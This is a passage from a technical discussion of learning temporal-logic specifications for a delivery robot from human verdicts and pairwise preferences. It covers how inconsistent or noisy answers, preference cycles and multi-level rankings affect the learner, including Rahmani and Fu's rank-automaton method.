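The solver can also miss a cycle. In the published encoding, a preference for X over Y means only that if Y is acceptable, so is X. A cycle therefore requires all the traces in it to have the same verdict, which isn't a contradiction. Suppose someone who wants C prefers t3 to t2 (a lone pickup), t2 to t6, and t6 to t3. The first answer rules out D, the second rules out A, and the third rules out C. That leaves B, which rejects all three traces, and the learner reports B without detecting an error. The graph search would have found the cycle. Verdicts on the three traces would then have shown that the preference for t6 over t3 was the mistake, because the person accepts only t3.

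To test the method with wrong answers, Shah and colleagues flipped a growing share of the answers for Tomita language 6. As the error rate rose, the learner dropped more answers and needed more queries to find the correct language. They show the totals in a bar chart without giving the numbers. The equivalence queries probably helped a lot if their counterexamples were always correct.

Many wrong comparisons never cause a contradiction. Some are harmless, because the order of two acceptable traces, or of two unacceptable ones, doesn't affect which formula is right. Others make the learner delete the right formula. If someone who wants C mistakenly says they prefer t4 to t3, as in the earlier example, the learner deletes C and keeps the other three candidates. If they then accept t1, only A remains, and there is no contradiction to show that it's the wrong formula.

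A person who consistently ranks traces by the number of deliveries will never produce a cycle, because numbers can't form one. Only verdicts on the same traces could expose the problem, and a learner designed to ask few questions has little reason to request them.

### When acceptability has more than two levels

A person may rank an idle day below a day on which the robot delivers everything it picks up, but above a day that ends with an undelivered parcel. In the running example, this puts t1 and t5 at the top, t3 in the middle, and t2, t4 and t6 at the bottom. If the person counts the middle level as acceptable, their verdicts fit C, and if not, they fit E. If they later change their verdict on t3, they may still see idle days the same way and only have moved the cut-off for what is acceptable.

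Rahmani and Fu (2025) learn such levels directly in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*. In their main example, a robot bee pollinates a garden. The best outcome is to pollinate tulips first and then at least one other kind of flower, and the worst is to pollinate nothing, only daisies, or only orchids. Two outcomes rank between these, and the person can't compare them with each other: pollinating only tulips, and pollinating two kinds of flower without starting with tulips. The learner has to discover both the outcomes and their order.

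It learns an automaton in which each state has a rank instead of being marked as accepting or rejecting.

1. It puts traces into the same group if the person finds them equally good, directly or through a chain of other traces. Each group is a rank.
2. It orders the ranks by the person's strict preferences, so that if X is above Y and Y is above Z, X is also above Z.
3. It builds a tree of all the traces and marks where each one ends with its rank.
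4. It merges states of the tree one pair at a time, and rejects any merger that would force two different ranks into one state.

Rahmani and Fu prove that this finds the smallest correct automaton if the comparisons include enough informative pairs. They assume that every comparison comes from one true and consistent preference order, and they have no procedure for handling noise. A single wrong answer of "equally good" can therefore affect many traces. If the person gives that answer for t3 and t4, the algorithm merges their entire groups and no longer distinguishes an idle robot from a lost parcel. A wrong strict preference can place each of two ranks above the other, and the algorithm has no step for resolving that contradiction.

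The method also needs far more answers than a person could give. With 200 random traces, each compared with half of the others, it found the correct automaton for nine of ten samples, but this required at least 10,000 comparisons. With 100 traces, it succeeded for three of ten. The learner doesn't choose its own questions, and it has to start again after each new comparison. Rahmani and Fu leave an active version to future work.

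### A ranking, two formulas or a question?

A ranking is the right output when the person's comparisons stay consistent but their verdicts on a middle group keep changing. A planner can use the ranking to choose the best available behaviour. A monitor that must raise an alarm or stay silent can't use it until someone decides where the cut-off is. For the delivery robot, a single verdict on t3 determines the cut-off. If the ranking has many levels, the learner can find the cut-off by binary search, starting with a trace from the middle level.

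Reporting two formulas makes sense when the conflict depends on circumstances. The person who accepts idle robots only when no parcels are waiting wants C on days without parcels and E on other days. Once the traces record whether parcels are waiting at the start (w), the single formula G(p → F d) ∧ (w → F d) covers both cases. Until then, more verdicts on p and d cannot resolve the conflict. Two formulas are less useful without a rule for choosing between them, but a robot that satisfies E also satisfies C, so following E is safe whenever there is something to deliver.

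The learner usually can't tell from the answers alone which of these situations it is in, and then it should ask the person. When a user's label disagrees with the current definition, Wang and colleagues ask the user for a short reason. For the delivery robot, the learner could show the two conflicting verdicts on t3 side by side and ask what was different. "I misread it", "I've changed my mind" and "there were parcels waiting the second time" each require a different repair, and a third yes-or-no verdict on t3 wouldn't distinguish between them.
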